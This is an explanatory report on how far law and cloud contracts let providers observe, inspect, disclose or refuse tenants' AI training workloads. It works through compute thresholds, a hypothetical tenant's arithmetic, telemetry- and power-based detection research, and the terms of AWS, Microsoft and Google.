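# Legal and contractual limits on cloud providers inspecting customer workloads

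## What a cloud provider is asked to find out

Cloud providers own data centres and rent out the computers in them over a network. Their customers, or tenants, use these machines for everything from payrolls to weather models. A handful use them to train large AI models, which means running enormous quantities of data through a program for weeks or months until it can write text or code. Many AI developers rent because the hardware costs so much up front. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft.

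Because a few cloud providers host so much AI training, researchers and governments have turned to them for information. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that providers keep records on their largest AI customers, check what those customers are doing and cut off any that break the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists billing records, automatic workload classification, identity checks and power monitoring as available tools. Foreign policy is another motive. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wants the United States to block China's remote access to data centres, and a provider can hardly apply such a block without knowing who its customers are.

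The provider has to decide whether a tenant is training a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model whose training takes at least as much computation as a legal threshold. It has to decide by lawful means, and other people have to believe the result. Regulators will want evidence that the provider did more than repeat what the tenant told it, while customers will want evidence that it looked at no more than it said it would. These demands conflict. A provider that read a tenant's source code could give a regulator a well-founded answer, but would probably alarm its other tenants. Relying on a declaration signed by the tenant would avoid that intrusion, but the declaration would be fairly weak evidence.

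### What the provider rents out

How much a provider can see depends first on what it has sold. The US standards institute's *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) sorts cloud services by how much the customer controls. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer gets processors, storage and network connections and installs its own software, including the operating system. With platform as a service, the customer brings an application and the provider runs the operating system underneath. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished application. Large-scale training on rented machines mostly uses IaaS, which providers sell in two forms.

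A bare-metal server is a whole physical machine on which the tenant's operating system runs directly, without a layer of the provider's software in between. *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (All Things Distributed, 2020) explains that AWS can sell machines this way because it moved much of the supporting work onto separate components, which made that layer optional. The provider still runs the building, the power supply and the network, so it can tell that a server is busy and how much traffic it exchanges with neighbouring servers, but it ordinarily cannot see the programs inside.

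A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. A program called a hypervisor runs beneath the tenant's operating system, divides the physical server into one or more virtual ones and keeps them apart. The provider controls the hypervisor, which gives it access it would not have on a bare-metal server. It can measure each virtual machine's processor and memory use and, on ordinary hardware, could technically read that memory as well. Confidential computing, which encrypts memory during use, is designed to prevent this. Whether the provider may use its access is a legal question.

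With managed AI services, the provider handles much more of the tenant's work. The tenant hands over a training script and the location of its data, and the provider's software starts the job, restarts it after faults and stores the results. This requires handling the job's settings, logs and often progress figures. If the tenant only sends questions to a finished model that the provider hosts, every question and answer passes through the provider's systems.

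Mell and Grance count metering among the essential characteristics of cloud computing, since a provider that pools machines among many customers has to measure each customer's use to allocate the machines and bill for them. Every provider therefore knows something about how much each customer uses, even if the customer has told it little.

### Customer content and usage data

Most of the rules that bind a provider depend on whether information is customer content or usage data. *Customer content* is what the tenant stores or processes, including its code, its training data, its users' prompts and the outputs they get back, and its model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. *Usage data* is what the provider's own systems record about the service, including orders, bills, the number of chips a tenant rented in a given month, machine hours, power draw, network volumes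 and faults.

Heim and colleagues draw a similar line. They found that providers already collect billing details and cluster-level readings such as power consumption, but typically cannot, by design, retain or inspect code, data and training settings. They warn that collecting and analyzing some technical metadata could itself expose details of the customer's data. Records can therefore be sensitive even when the provider's own equipment produced them.

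A file name can be hard to classify as either customer content or technical data. A tenant that saves a file called "pretrain-400b-step-90000" in the provider's storage service has chosen words that reveal a training run, well under way, for a model of perhaps 400 billion parameters. But the storage service uses the name to find the file, so the provider's index and access logs record it beside plainly technical entries. If the tenant instead keeps the file on a rented disk encrypted with its own key, the provider stores only scrambled blocks and never receives a readable name.

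Job names raise the same difficulty. On a managed service, the tenant types a label for each task, and the provider's scheduling software records it in logs and perhaps on the bill. On bare metal, the tenant can run its own scheduler, which keeps the label on the rented machines. A job name is content in that the customer wrote it, but it is also usage data in that the provider needs it to run the service, and contracts and statutes can classify it differently. Job names are also weak evidence of what a workload does, because a tenant can call a training run "weather-test".

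Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that the telecoms company C Spire has contracts that forbid OpenAI and Anthropic to train models on its data but let both collect "technical usage data". C Spire believes the phrase covers which applications the models connect to, and complains that neither company has made clear what it gathers. These contracts cover AI models, not servers, but a cloud tenant whose agreement uses the words "usage data" has the same reason to ask what they include.

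### FLOP and the legal thresholds

Legislators chose to define frontier models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. This is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip works.

Training compute is a useful measure because people can estimate it from outside, before anyone has tested the model. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, point out that chips and their use are easy to count, and that a model's performance on its training objective improves predictably with more compute. They also concede the measure's weakness. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what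 models like GPT-4 took. A FLOP threshold could therefore miss dangerous models that are small.

In the European Union, Article 51 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so belongs to the class of models with systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer may argue that its model should not be in this class, and the European Commission may add a model that is below the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or after learning that it will. (The Act calls the developer the "provider", which does not mean a cloud provider here.) According to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, three or four existing systems exceeded the threshold in March 2024.

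US state law uses a figure ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. According to *United States*, a survey of the new rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, California's law applies from January 2026 and New York's from January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The US has no single comprehensive federal statute on AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirms.

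The 10^26 threshold predates the state laws. It comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order told developers to report training runs above that size and started work on rules that would require cloud providers to report such runs by foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it no longer binds anyone. The threshold could also change. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that would set the threshold at 10^25, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

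The duties in the AI Act and the Californian and New York laws apply to model developers. Cloud providers have their own reporting duties, some in force and some only proposed, which work differently. But the thresholds for developers are the only legal definition of "frontier" available to providers.

### Tenant T

Tenant T, a hypothetical customer with staff in Germany, reserves 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days from a US provider. When asked what the machines are for, it says only "machine learning".

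Some arithmetic is possible at once. An H100 has a rated peak of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training, and 90 days contain 7,776,000 seconds. So the most that T could do is

16,384 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP.

No real training run gets that much, because chips wait for data, for one another and for repairs. If T keeps the chips at a third to two-fifths of their peak, it will get roughly 4 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP from the reservation. That is about half the Californian threshold and well over the European one, which a single run on the whole cluster would pass in about three weeks.

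The Californian result is uncertain because it depends on which number format T uses. To reach 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, T would have to sustain 79 percent of peak, which is not plausible. But the H100 is rated about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a tenant that trained mainly in that format would need only about 40 percent of the higher peak, which is hard to achieve but not absurd. T's code shows which format it uses, but its order form does not.

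The reservation also does not show that T is training one model. The same chips could train fifty small models or answer questions for the users of a finished one, and both uses are "machine learning". T may also have begun a run with another provider last spring and be finishing it here, in which case the model's total training compute is larger than this provider can calculate. The European threshold matters to T only if it places the model on the EU market. Having German employees does not bring T under those rules, although their names, logins and activity records do raise questions of data-protection law.

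### Four separate acts

Oversight proposals tend to combine several measures for dealing with T. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for instance, proposes that providers log all access and usage and turn away unverified customers who want computing power above a threshold, and that chips automatically send metadata to oversight bodies. A provider's lawyer has to assess each measure separately, because different rules apply to each.

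*Observing* means recording and analysing information the service generates as it runs: machine hours, traffic between servers and electricity use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used the power draw of a single chip to distinguish training from other work with 97 percent accuracy.

*Opening content* means reading T's code, data, weights, prompts or outputs, whether a person or a program does it. *Disclosing to a government* means passing on what the provider knows, including usage data and even T's name. *Refusing service* means turning T away at the start, suspending its account or slowing its machines.

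Heim and colleagues similarly distinguish record keeping, verification and enforcement, and treat reporting to the authorities separately. Their "verification", however, covers both classifying a workload from usage data and checking the code or training data, which at present generally requires direct access to content. A legal analysis has to separate the two, because a right to read usage data does not include a right to inspect the customer's content.

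Any of the four can happen without the others, and whether one is lawful doesn't settle whether another is. The provider might study T's power draw for months and tell nobody. It might refuse the reservation because T will not explain itself, without ever looking inside a machine. It might have to hand over T's billing records under a valid legal demand without ever considering whether T trains models. An engineer might open one of T's files, at T's request, to repair a fault.

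### The order of questions

It makes sense for the provider to begin with the information that intrudes least and to go further only if the answer is still open. For Tenant T the questions then run as follows:

1. What do the order, the bills and the routine technical readings already show about T's work, and how certain is the inference?
2. If they leave doubt, does the contract with T allow the provider to ask for more, or to look for itself?
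3. Does US communications law permit that look, and does it permit the provider to tell anyone what it found?
4. Which of the records concern identifiable people, such as T's staff in Germany, and on what basis may the provider use them under European law?
5. Would the answers change if a government had ordered the monitoring?
6. Has T encrypted its work so that the provider could not read it even with permission?
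7. Once the provider knows, or the law treats it as knowing, that T is training a frontier model, whom must it tell, and could that duty collide with promises it has made to customers abroad?
8. Will T and the other tenants stay after they learn what the provider does?

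## What usage records and telemetry already reveal

Before Tenant T's first job starts, the provider has T's name, payment details, a 90-day reservation for 16,384 H100 chips and a plan of the network that connects them. Once the machines are running, the provider also has readings of power, traffic and faults. Providers already collect most of this to bill correctly and keep the equipment working, so answering the lawyer's first question mostly means analysing existing records.

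In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed using these records as the basis for record keeping and verification. Their account of what providers collect draws on privacy policies and six interviews with large and small providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The sample is small and the interviews are becoming dated, but providers are unlikely to have stopped metering usage and monitoring faults since then.

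The table lists the signals from least to most intrusive, for a tenant that rents infrastructure and installs its own software.

| Signal | Who holds it | Collected today? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Provider's sales and billing staff | Yes, for billing and fraud checks | Who is renting, if the details are true |
| Reservation size and length | Provider's billing system | Yes, for billing | The most computation the tenant could do |
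| Chip type and interconnect | Provider's billing and inventory systems | Yes, for billing and maintenance | Whether the chips could work together on one large model |
| Machine hours | Provider's billing system | Yes, for billing | How long the tenant had the machines, but not how hard it worked them |
| Power draw | Provider, or the building's owner | Yes for whole clusters, for maintenance | Whether the chips are busy; with a fast meter, possibly whether they are training |
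| Network volume and pattern | Provider | Yes, for maintenance and sometimes billing | Which machines work together, and how much traffic leaves the cluster |
| Hardware counters | Whoever runs the software on the server | By some providers, for maintenance | How hard each part of a chip is working |
| Content | Tenant | No | The model's size, its training data and its purpose |

### Orders, bills and the network plan

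Identity records include names, card numbers, internet addresses, login times and device identifiers. They are easy to collect, but customers can fake much of this information, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, whose "enhanced due diligence" on risky customers can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's ultimate owners. Such checks would be unreasonable for everyone who rents a web server, but they are feasible for the few customers who rent 16,000 advanced chips. T's login records reveal more about its engineers than about its model.

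The order is much harder to falsify, because the provider supplies the machines and counts the hours itself. Heim and colleagues argue that in 2024 a request for tens of thousands of AI chips on one high-bandwidth network made it much more likely that the customer planned large-scale training. Training a single model requires such a network because thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step. Chips that answer users' questions can work in far smaller groups, so if T insisted on having all 16,384 chips on one fast network, it would be paying for something that serving a finished model rarely needs.

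The provider can tell from the network plan which machines could have shared a job, even if nobody measured whether they did. It can also use the chip type to add up total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of computing speed.

### The arithmetic for Tenant T

The provider can estimate T's computation from its own order book with one multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation

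Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve, and it is the only term the order does not specify. T's ceiling of 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP assumes 100 percent utilisation; at 40 percent, the total is about 5 × 10^25. T passes the European threshold at 8 percent, a level that almost any serious use of the cluster would exceed.

So the reservation alone shows that T has the capacity to cross the European threshold. To cross California's in the first 90 days, T would have to run the chips at an implausible 79 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. But if T renewed once and kept utilization at 40 percent, the two reservations would total 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, just over California's threshold. A provider that does the calculation at signing should therefore repeat it at renewal.

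The utilisation figure in Nvidia's management software measures the share of time a chip was running anything at all. It can be 100 percent while the chip is doing arithmetic at less than half its rated speed, so a provider that used it in the formula would overstate T's total.

Published estimates also need checking. Heim and colleagues estimate that performing 10^26 operations in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s at 34 percent utilisation. At the same utilisation and the rated speed used here, about 38,000 would be enough. A provider that looked closely only at clusters of 60,000 or more would miss some smaller clusters that could cross the 10^26 threshold.

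Measurement can narrow the estimate. Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical compute budget, calculated from the hardware and the hours, from an empirical one, based on readings from the machines in use. If the readings showed that T's cluster was idle for 30 of the 90 days, the 40 percent estimate would fall to 3.4 × 10^25.

Even then, the result is an upper limit for any single model. T may have used part of the total on failed attempts and tests. If it divided the computation equally among fifty models, each would have taken about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. The total also doesn't show T's purpose, since a weather model and a chatbot can use the same number of operations.

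### When one provider sees only part of the work

These sums assume that one provider bills T directly for all of its work through a single account. If T rents under several accounts, each account's total understates the work, and the provider has to link the accounts through payment details or common ownership. If T rents through a reseller, the provider's customer is the reseller, and T's name may appear only in the reseller's records. If T divides its work between two cloud providers, neither has the full total.

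Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring", in which people split a bank transfer into smaller ones to stay below the reporting threshold. They recommend standard reporting across providers, so that totals can be combined. They also want each provider to estimate speed as well as volume, because a tenant that trains in stages at several providers may never reach a threshold at any one of them. At 40 percent utilisation, T's cluster performs about 6.5 × 10^18 operations a second, enough to pass 10^25 operations in 18 days and 10^26 in 179. A provider that recorded the speed would know T could train at frontier scale even if T left after two weeks.

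### Reading power draw

An ordinary power reading shows roughly how busy T's chips are, although Heim and colleagues caution that power does not rise in proportion to performance. Moment-to-moment changes in power are more informative. In large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together, then wait while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, so their combined power draw rises and falls regularly. Serving does not produce this pattern in most systems, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

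Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter for a whole facility could detect this beat. Their method divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each one. It then looks for a strong frequency that persists from frame to frame. The frequency can drift, since slow chips and overheating change the pace of a real training run, but every jump lowers the score. With moderate drift, a simpler test for a fixed frequency detected only 23 percent of runs. The tracking method detected at least 96 percent at every level of drift they tried, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

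All of those readings came from a simulation, because facility-scale measurements are proprietary. The team took its model of training power from published work and built its own model of serving power, which it has not checked against real traces. Metering T may also be harder than metering the simulated facility. In the simulation, one job used nine-tenths of the peak computing power behind the meter, but T may share a building with hundreds of other tenants, in which case T would need its own meter.

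The meter has to be fast, too. Detection held up when the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second, but fell to 33 percent at one reading a second. A provider that stores one reading a minute for its energy accounts could not use the method without new equipment. The method also detects a rhythm that other work can share. Kimpson and colleagues name bulk evaluation of a finished model as one possible source of false alarms. Batteries that smooth a data centre's demand on the electricity grid could remove the rhythm altogether.

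Sensors closer to the chip pick up more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp, who reported 97 percent accuracy, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered seventeen openly available language models, with between 4 and 21 billion parameters, and twenty-five kinds of non-AI activity, including an idle chip. They tested the classifier on models excluded from its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power at the end of each step, when the software updates the model's weights, because that work depends mainly on memory speed.

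Keeping only one in every 256 samples barely reduced accuracy, which suggests that a cheaper sensor might be enough. But each sensor would still have to sit on a chip's own power supply, and T has 16,384 chips, so the provider would probably have to put sensors on only some of them.

### Network traffic and hardware counters

Heim and colleagues expect frontier training to produce regular traffic between machines and little communication with the outside internet. If T were serving a popular chatbot, requests would steadily enter the cluster and answers would leave it. The absence of that flow is only weak evidence that T is training a model, because T might be running a finished model over its own documents. Traffic records are probably most useful for ruling out particular uses of the machines. If the machines never exchanged data during the reservation, they did not jointly train one large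 model over that network.

Hardware counters are readings from the chip itself, such as how busy it is, how much memory is in use, its temperature and its power draw. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of them once a second. Their dataset has 1,404 runs of training, serving, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and other work on nine Nvidia chip models. A classifier that used the readings to detect training was right 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly labelled 3.06 percent of the other work as training. When they withheld one chip model and trained the classifier on the other eight, it still scored above 99 percent on undisguised work.

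Training can be distinguished from serving because it includes an extra step. After processing a piece of text, the model works backwards through the same calculation to find out how its weights should change. This step takes about twice as much computation as the initial processing, and serving does not need it. Rahman and Tajdari found training across several chips easier to recognise than training on one, partly because of the extra traffic between chips. Their classifier's accuracy fell when they disguised the work, most of all when it had not been trained on that disguise.

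Counters of this kind put no noticeable load on the machine, but more detailed ones do. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring method whose profiling tool makes programs take 13 to 54 times as long to run, which no paying tenant would accept.

Access to the counters depends on the type of service the provider has sold. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant does not control the server's underlying operating system, so the provider can trust what it reads. On a bare-metal server, the tenant does control it, so the provider would have to ask the tenant to run the monitoring software, and the tenant could stop it or alter the readings. The provider still controls the meters on the power supply and the network switches, which is a reason to prefer them even though they measure less.

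### From test benches to a large cluster

Rahman and Tajdari worked with at most eight chips at once, and the studies that measured power each used one chip. T's cluster has more than two thousand times as many chips as the largest of these set-ups. The larger size may well help, since more chips produce a stronger common rhythm and more traffic, but nobody has published a test on a commercial cluster with paying customers.

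Heim and colleagues raised a similar doubt about older research. Classifiers trained on more than 3,000 jobs from a university supercomputer had reached 95 percent accuracy, but researchers in this field mostly generated their own examples, so their software was more uniform than real customers' would be. Heim and colleagues also thought even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The newer error rates are lower, but they could still produce many false alarms across a large customer base.

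The distinction between training and serving may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that their signatures could become harder to tell apart as the two kinds of work converge. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, since the model generates many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. A classifier might label much of that work as serving, although it is all part of training the model.

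Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first identify which of its hardware configurations could train a frontier model, then ask the customers renting them to declare what they are doing, and compare their answers with an automatic classification of the workloads. Staff would follow up when the classification is uncertain.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried a stricter version on one H200. He recorded the chip's current during permitted work, which was serving a model or idling, and had a program flag anything that looked different. The program needed no examples of forbidden training, yet it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among serving, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted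 work.

The experiment used a small model of 168 million parameters, and its success depended on the reference recordings. When the recordings left out a kind of permitted work, the program could raise constant alarms, which at least shows that something is wrong. Kimpson found that the program could miss hidden training, with no sign that it had failed, when the recordings included training by mistake or by design. An auditor would therefore want to know who made the recordings and what was running at the time.

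For T, the difficulty comes earlier, because almost any usage a meter could detect is consistent with its declaration of "machine learning". The provider could check a more specific statement, such as "serving one finished model, no training".

### Nvidia's fleet-monitoring requirement

The chip's manufacturer may also receive some of these readings. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia was "expanding our compliance programs and safeguards". According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software will be used to verify the identity and location of chips during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency.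 It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for operators that fail to comply, according to TechRadar, and has given no start date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

The requirement extends an earlier, narrower one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had reported that cloud companies in that region must enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Enrolment was voluntary for everyone else. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, had doubted that the software would do much against smuggling because operators could decline it.

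Nvidia says it wants to find out where its chips are, and none of these reports describes it distinguishing training from other work. But the software records much of the data a classifier would use to do that. Jacobs lists chip utilisation, memory bandwidth, the performance of links between chips and short spikes in power. TecnoAndroid describes a read-only program on each server that sends its readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. It is less clear how much Nvidia itself can see, because Tom's Hardware reported that the company does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

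T's provider is American, so the requirement does not apply to it directly. The requirement could still matter if the provider filled part of T's order with capacity leased from a neocloud abroad. A third company might then hold detailed readings of T's work, and T might not know. The readings from T's chips would also be easier to dispute than those from newer chips. Converge Digest lists Hopper, the H100's generation, among the chips the software monitors, but attestation (a signed statement from the hardware) works only on the two later generations.

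### What only the content would show

T's training script and settings would answer most of the remaining questions. They would also allow a separate estimate of the computation. A standard rule of thumb for language models counts two operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, on the way forward and four on the way back:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If T's settings described a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the run would take about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is less than the 5 × 10^25 that the reservation yields at 40 percent utilisation, and well over the European threshold. (For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the rule uses only the number active for each token.) The provider could confirm from usage data that the cluster had worked long enough to complete such a run, but could not determine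 the number of parameters or tokens. To learn those, it would have to ask T or open T's files.

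## What provider contracts promise and where they allow access

The contract is the first thing that determines whether the provider can demand an explanation from Tenant T or open T's files itself. A cloud contract consists of several documents that the provider writes and most customers accept without changes. T is renting 16,384 chips, so it can probably negotiate, but the negotiation will start from the provider's standard documents.

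The provider's lawyer needs to find out how the contract documents define the customer's data, what the provider may use it for, and what exceptions they make for legal demands, security and abuse. The lawyer then needs to check what the acceptable-use policy prohibits, what the provider may do when it suspects a violation, and what notice it must give. The answers depend on which document prevails when two conflict.

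### Which document prevails

The main contract at Amazon Web Services (AWS) is its Customer Agreement. The version dated 1 June 2026 takes priority over the acceptable-use policy and the privacy notice (AWS, 2026). But the Service Terms, dated 11 May (AWS, 2026), contain rules for individual products and take priority over the agreement.

Microsoft puts its main promises about customer data in a data protection addendum. The 1 April 2025 edition takes priority over the rest of the customer's contract, except for privacy and security terms written for a particular product (Microsoft, 2025). The acceptable-use policy is in separate terms for online services, which also rank below the addendum.

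At both companies, then, the terms for a single product could include a right to monitor, and a lawyer who read only the main contract would miss it. Providers often add product-specific terms. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) records new terms for its Azure Capacity Blocks product on 1 May 2026, and Google (2026) lists new terms for Compute Engine, its virtual-machine service, on 4 May.

The terms that apply can also depend on when the customer signed. Microsoft keeps the same addendum in force for the length of a subscription, except for terms covering new features, so a 90-day subscription would run under one edition. AWS may change its agreement at any time by posting a new version, which customers accept by continuing to use the service. If AWS added a monitoring right in the sixth week of T's reservation, T would have to accept it or stop its training run, and might still owe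 the money it had committed.

Recent revisions appear to have left the central promises unchanged. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a later version of the AWS agreement that changed the rules on which Amazon company a customer contracts with. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) reported that Microsoft's edition of 22 May 2026 kept its bans on profiling and advertising and its rules on police requests. Microsoft (2026) has since issued a November edition, which T's lawyer should compare with the earlier wording before signing.

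Google's Cloud Data Processing Addendum covers customer data. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, Google may process that data only as the addendum describes. The Google Cloud Privacy Notice covers the personal information Google collects while running the service, and a 2023 version describes how Google uses it.

| | Amazon Web Services | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
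| Version | AWS Customer Agreement, 1 June 2026 | Microsoft addendum, 1 April 2025; Microsoft online services terms, August 2026 | Google privacy notice, 2023; terms as summarised by ConductAtlas |
| Customer content | What the customer transfers, and "any computational results" it derives | Data and software "provided to Microsoft by, or on behalf of, Customer" | "Customer Data" |
| When the provider may use it | "as necessary to maintain or provide the Services", or to obey the law or a binding order | To provide the service on the customer's "documented instructions"; limited statistics for business operations | As the processing addendum describes |
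| Usage data | No specific rule for machine readings | Four business purposes, "without accessing or analyzing the content" | Personal information only; uses include action against "fraud, abuse, security risks" |
| Suspension | "immediately upon notice", on listed grounds | "only to the extent reasonably necessary", usually after notice | If a breach of the acceptable-use policy is unresolved within 24 hours |
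| Disclosure to governments | Content only if the law or a binding order requires it | Content, personal data and confidential information only if the law requires it | May use personal information to answer an "enforceable governmental request" |

### What counts as the customer's data

T's training script and text collection are plainly content under the AWS definition. The model weights are also content because they are the results of computation. The definition excludes "Account Information", such as names, email addresses and billing details, which AWS handles under its privacy notice.

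Microsoft's definition covers the weights less clearly, because T would create them on Microsoft's machines rather than bring them from outside. It would be odd to protect the training data but not the finished model, and Microsoft expressly counts the output of its own generative AI services as customer data. Still, a developer that rents from Microsoft would be wise to have the contract mention weights by name.

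Neither definition mentions power draw, machine hours or traffic between servers. The provider's equipment produces those readings, and T neither uploads them nor derives them from its work. But T itself sends the provider the names of files it puts in a storage service, which makes those names content under the AWS wording. A cautious provider would therefore keep file names, and probably job names, out of any routine check.

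### When the provider may open content

A rented server works equally well whether T uses it to train a language model or simulate the weather, so reading T's script does not seem to meet AWS's requirement that access be "necessary to maintain or provide the Services". The exception for legal compliance gives AWS little basis for access either. The AI Act and California's frontier-model law bind only the developer, so AWS does not need to open T's files to obey them. The exception would apply if a law required AWS itself to identify training runs and AWS could not comply from its own records.

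If a government agency asked AWS to find out what T was training but had no binding order, the request would not justify access to T's files. AWS could still terminate T's service, because it may end the contract immediately to comply with "the law or requests of governmental entities".

Microsoft has slightly more room for argument. Under its addendum, providing a product includes preventing, detecting and repairing problems, and improving security. Microsoft could try to describe a check for frontier training as a security measure, but it would have to explain how a lawful training run threatened the product's security. The addendum rules out any other purpose unless the customer has instructed Microsoft to pursue it. If T agreed to an inspection, T and Microsoft could amend the contract to instruct Microsoft to verify T's declaration, and the inspection would then fall within the permitted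 purposes.

Contracts for managed AI services give providers wider permission to inspect use. Microsoft says it may run automated classifiers on its AI services to detect breaches of its acceptable-use policy and its code of conduct for AI. It updated its terms to cover this on 1 May 2026, according to its *Summary of Changes*. ConductAtlas reports that Google staff may log and review prompts when the company's tools detect a possible violation. That permission covers prompts, which do not include a training script on a rented server, and Microsoft's general terms contain no similar sentence about ordinary rented machines. T would probably face these checks only if it also used the providers' AI services.

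*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a legal analysis of proposals to oversee AI through computing power, also finds that the three large providers have policies limiting when they may access customer data. Lu argues that rules requiring providers to report what a model might be capable of could force them to break those promises, since machine hours alone would not show a model's capabilities.

### Whether usage data may serve as evidence

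Google calls its category "service data" and defines it as personal information that it collects or generates while providing and administering its cloud services, excluding customer data. Service data includes account details and payment records. Google's 2023 notice allowed the company to search service data for patterns, and to have people review it, to prevent harm to customers, the public or Google.

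Of the three providers' texts, this notice comes closest to permitting a check for frontier training. But the harms it listed were fraud, abuse, security risks and technical faults, and size alone does not make a training run any of these. The wording may have changed since. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Privacy* (2026) reports that a new version took effect on 15 October 2026 and mentions an added section on Turkish law.

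The definition limits service data to personal information. This includes the login times of T's engineers but usually not the power draw of T's cluster, so the notice neither permits nor forbids Google to analyse the power draw.

Microsoft's terms are more complicated but have a similar result. The customer authorises Microsoft to produce statistics for its own "business operations", which Microsoft limits to four purposes: billing and account management, commissions and partner payments, internal reporting and planning, and financial reporting. Planning includes capacity forecasts, so Microsoft may well calculate how many chip-hours T will use. Giving that figure to a team that looks for frontier training would be a new purpose, and the addendum forbids using customer data and personal data for new purposes.

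But a meter on T's racks records neither of these. Microsoft could estimate T's total computation without using a name, a login or a file. The estimate doesn't need individual engineers' activity logs. If Microsoft added them, the addendum would restrict it much more, since Microsoft treats even pseudonymised identifiers as personal data.

The AWS Customer Agreement has no clause on machine readings. It therefore does not stop AWS from analysing them, but it also gives AWS no express permission to cite if T complains. Communications and data-protection statutes may still apply.

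The two contracts differ more on passing the result to a government. Microsoft promises not to disclose content or any other data it processes in connection with the service that is the customer's confidential information. If T's contract treats the size of its cluster as confidential, Microsoft may not volunteer that figure to an agency. AWS's equivalent promise covers only content, and its confidentiality clause protects AWS's own information. A tenant that wants AWS to keep its chip-hours secret would need to negotiate that separately.

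### Investigating a tenant that has broken no rule

Providers usually investigate customers under their acceptable-use policies. Microsoft's policy forbids illegal use, attacks on other systems, spam, malware and cryptocurrency mining, among other things, but it does not forbid training large models. The ban on mining shows that Microsoft is willing to prohibit a whole type of workload. It could prohibit large training runs, or require customers to declare them first, by adding a line to the same list.

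Microsoft's ban on using an online service "to replicate product functionality" probably does not cover T. A new chatbot could do many of the things that Microsoft's own AI products do, but if that were enough to break the rule, Microsoft would be forbidding AI developers to build competing products on machines that it rents to them. The terms also contain a narrower rule, which stops customers from using the output of Microsoft's generative AI services to train models with "substantially similar functionality". That rule would be largely unnecessary if the general ban already covered every competing model. The narrower rule would matter to T only if T's training data included such output.

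According to ConductAtlas' *AWS Acceptable Use Policy*, Amazon has an express right to investigate activity it suspects of violating the policy, and may remove content or disable access. Customers must help remedy any violation Amazon identifies. The right to investigate applies only when Amazon suspects a violation, and a reservation of 16,384 chips is not evidence of one.

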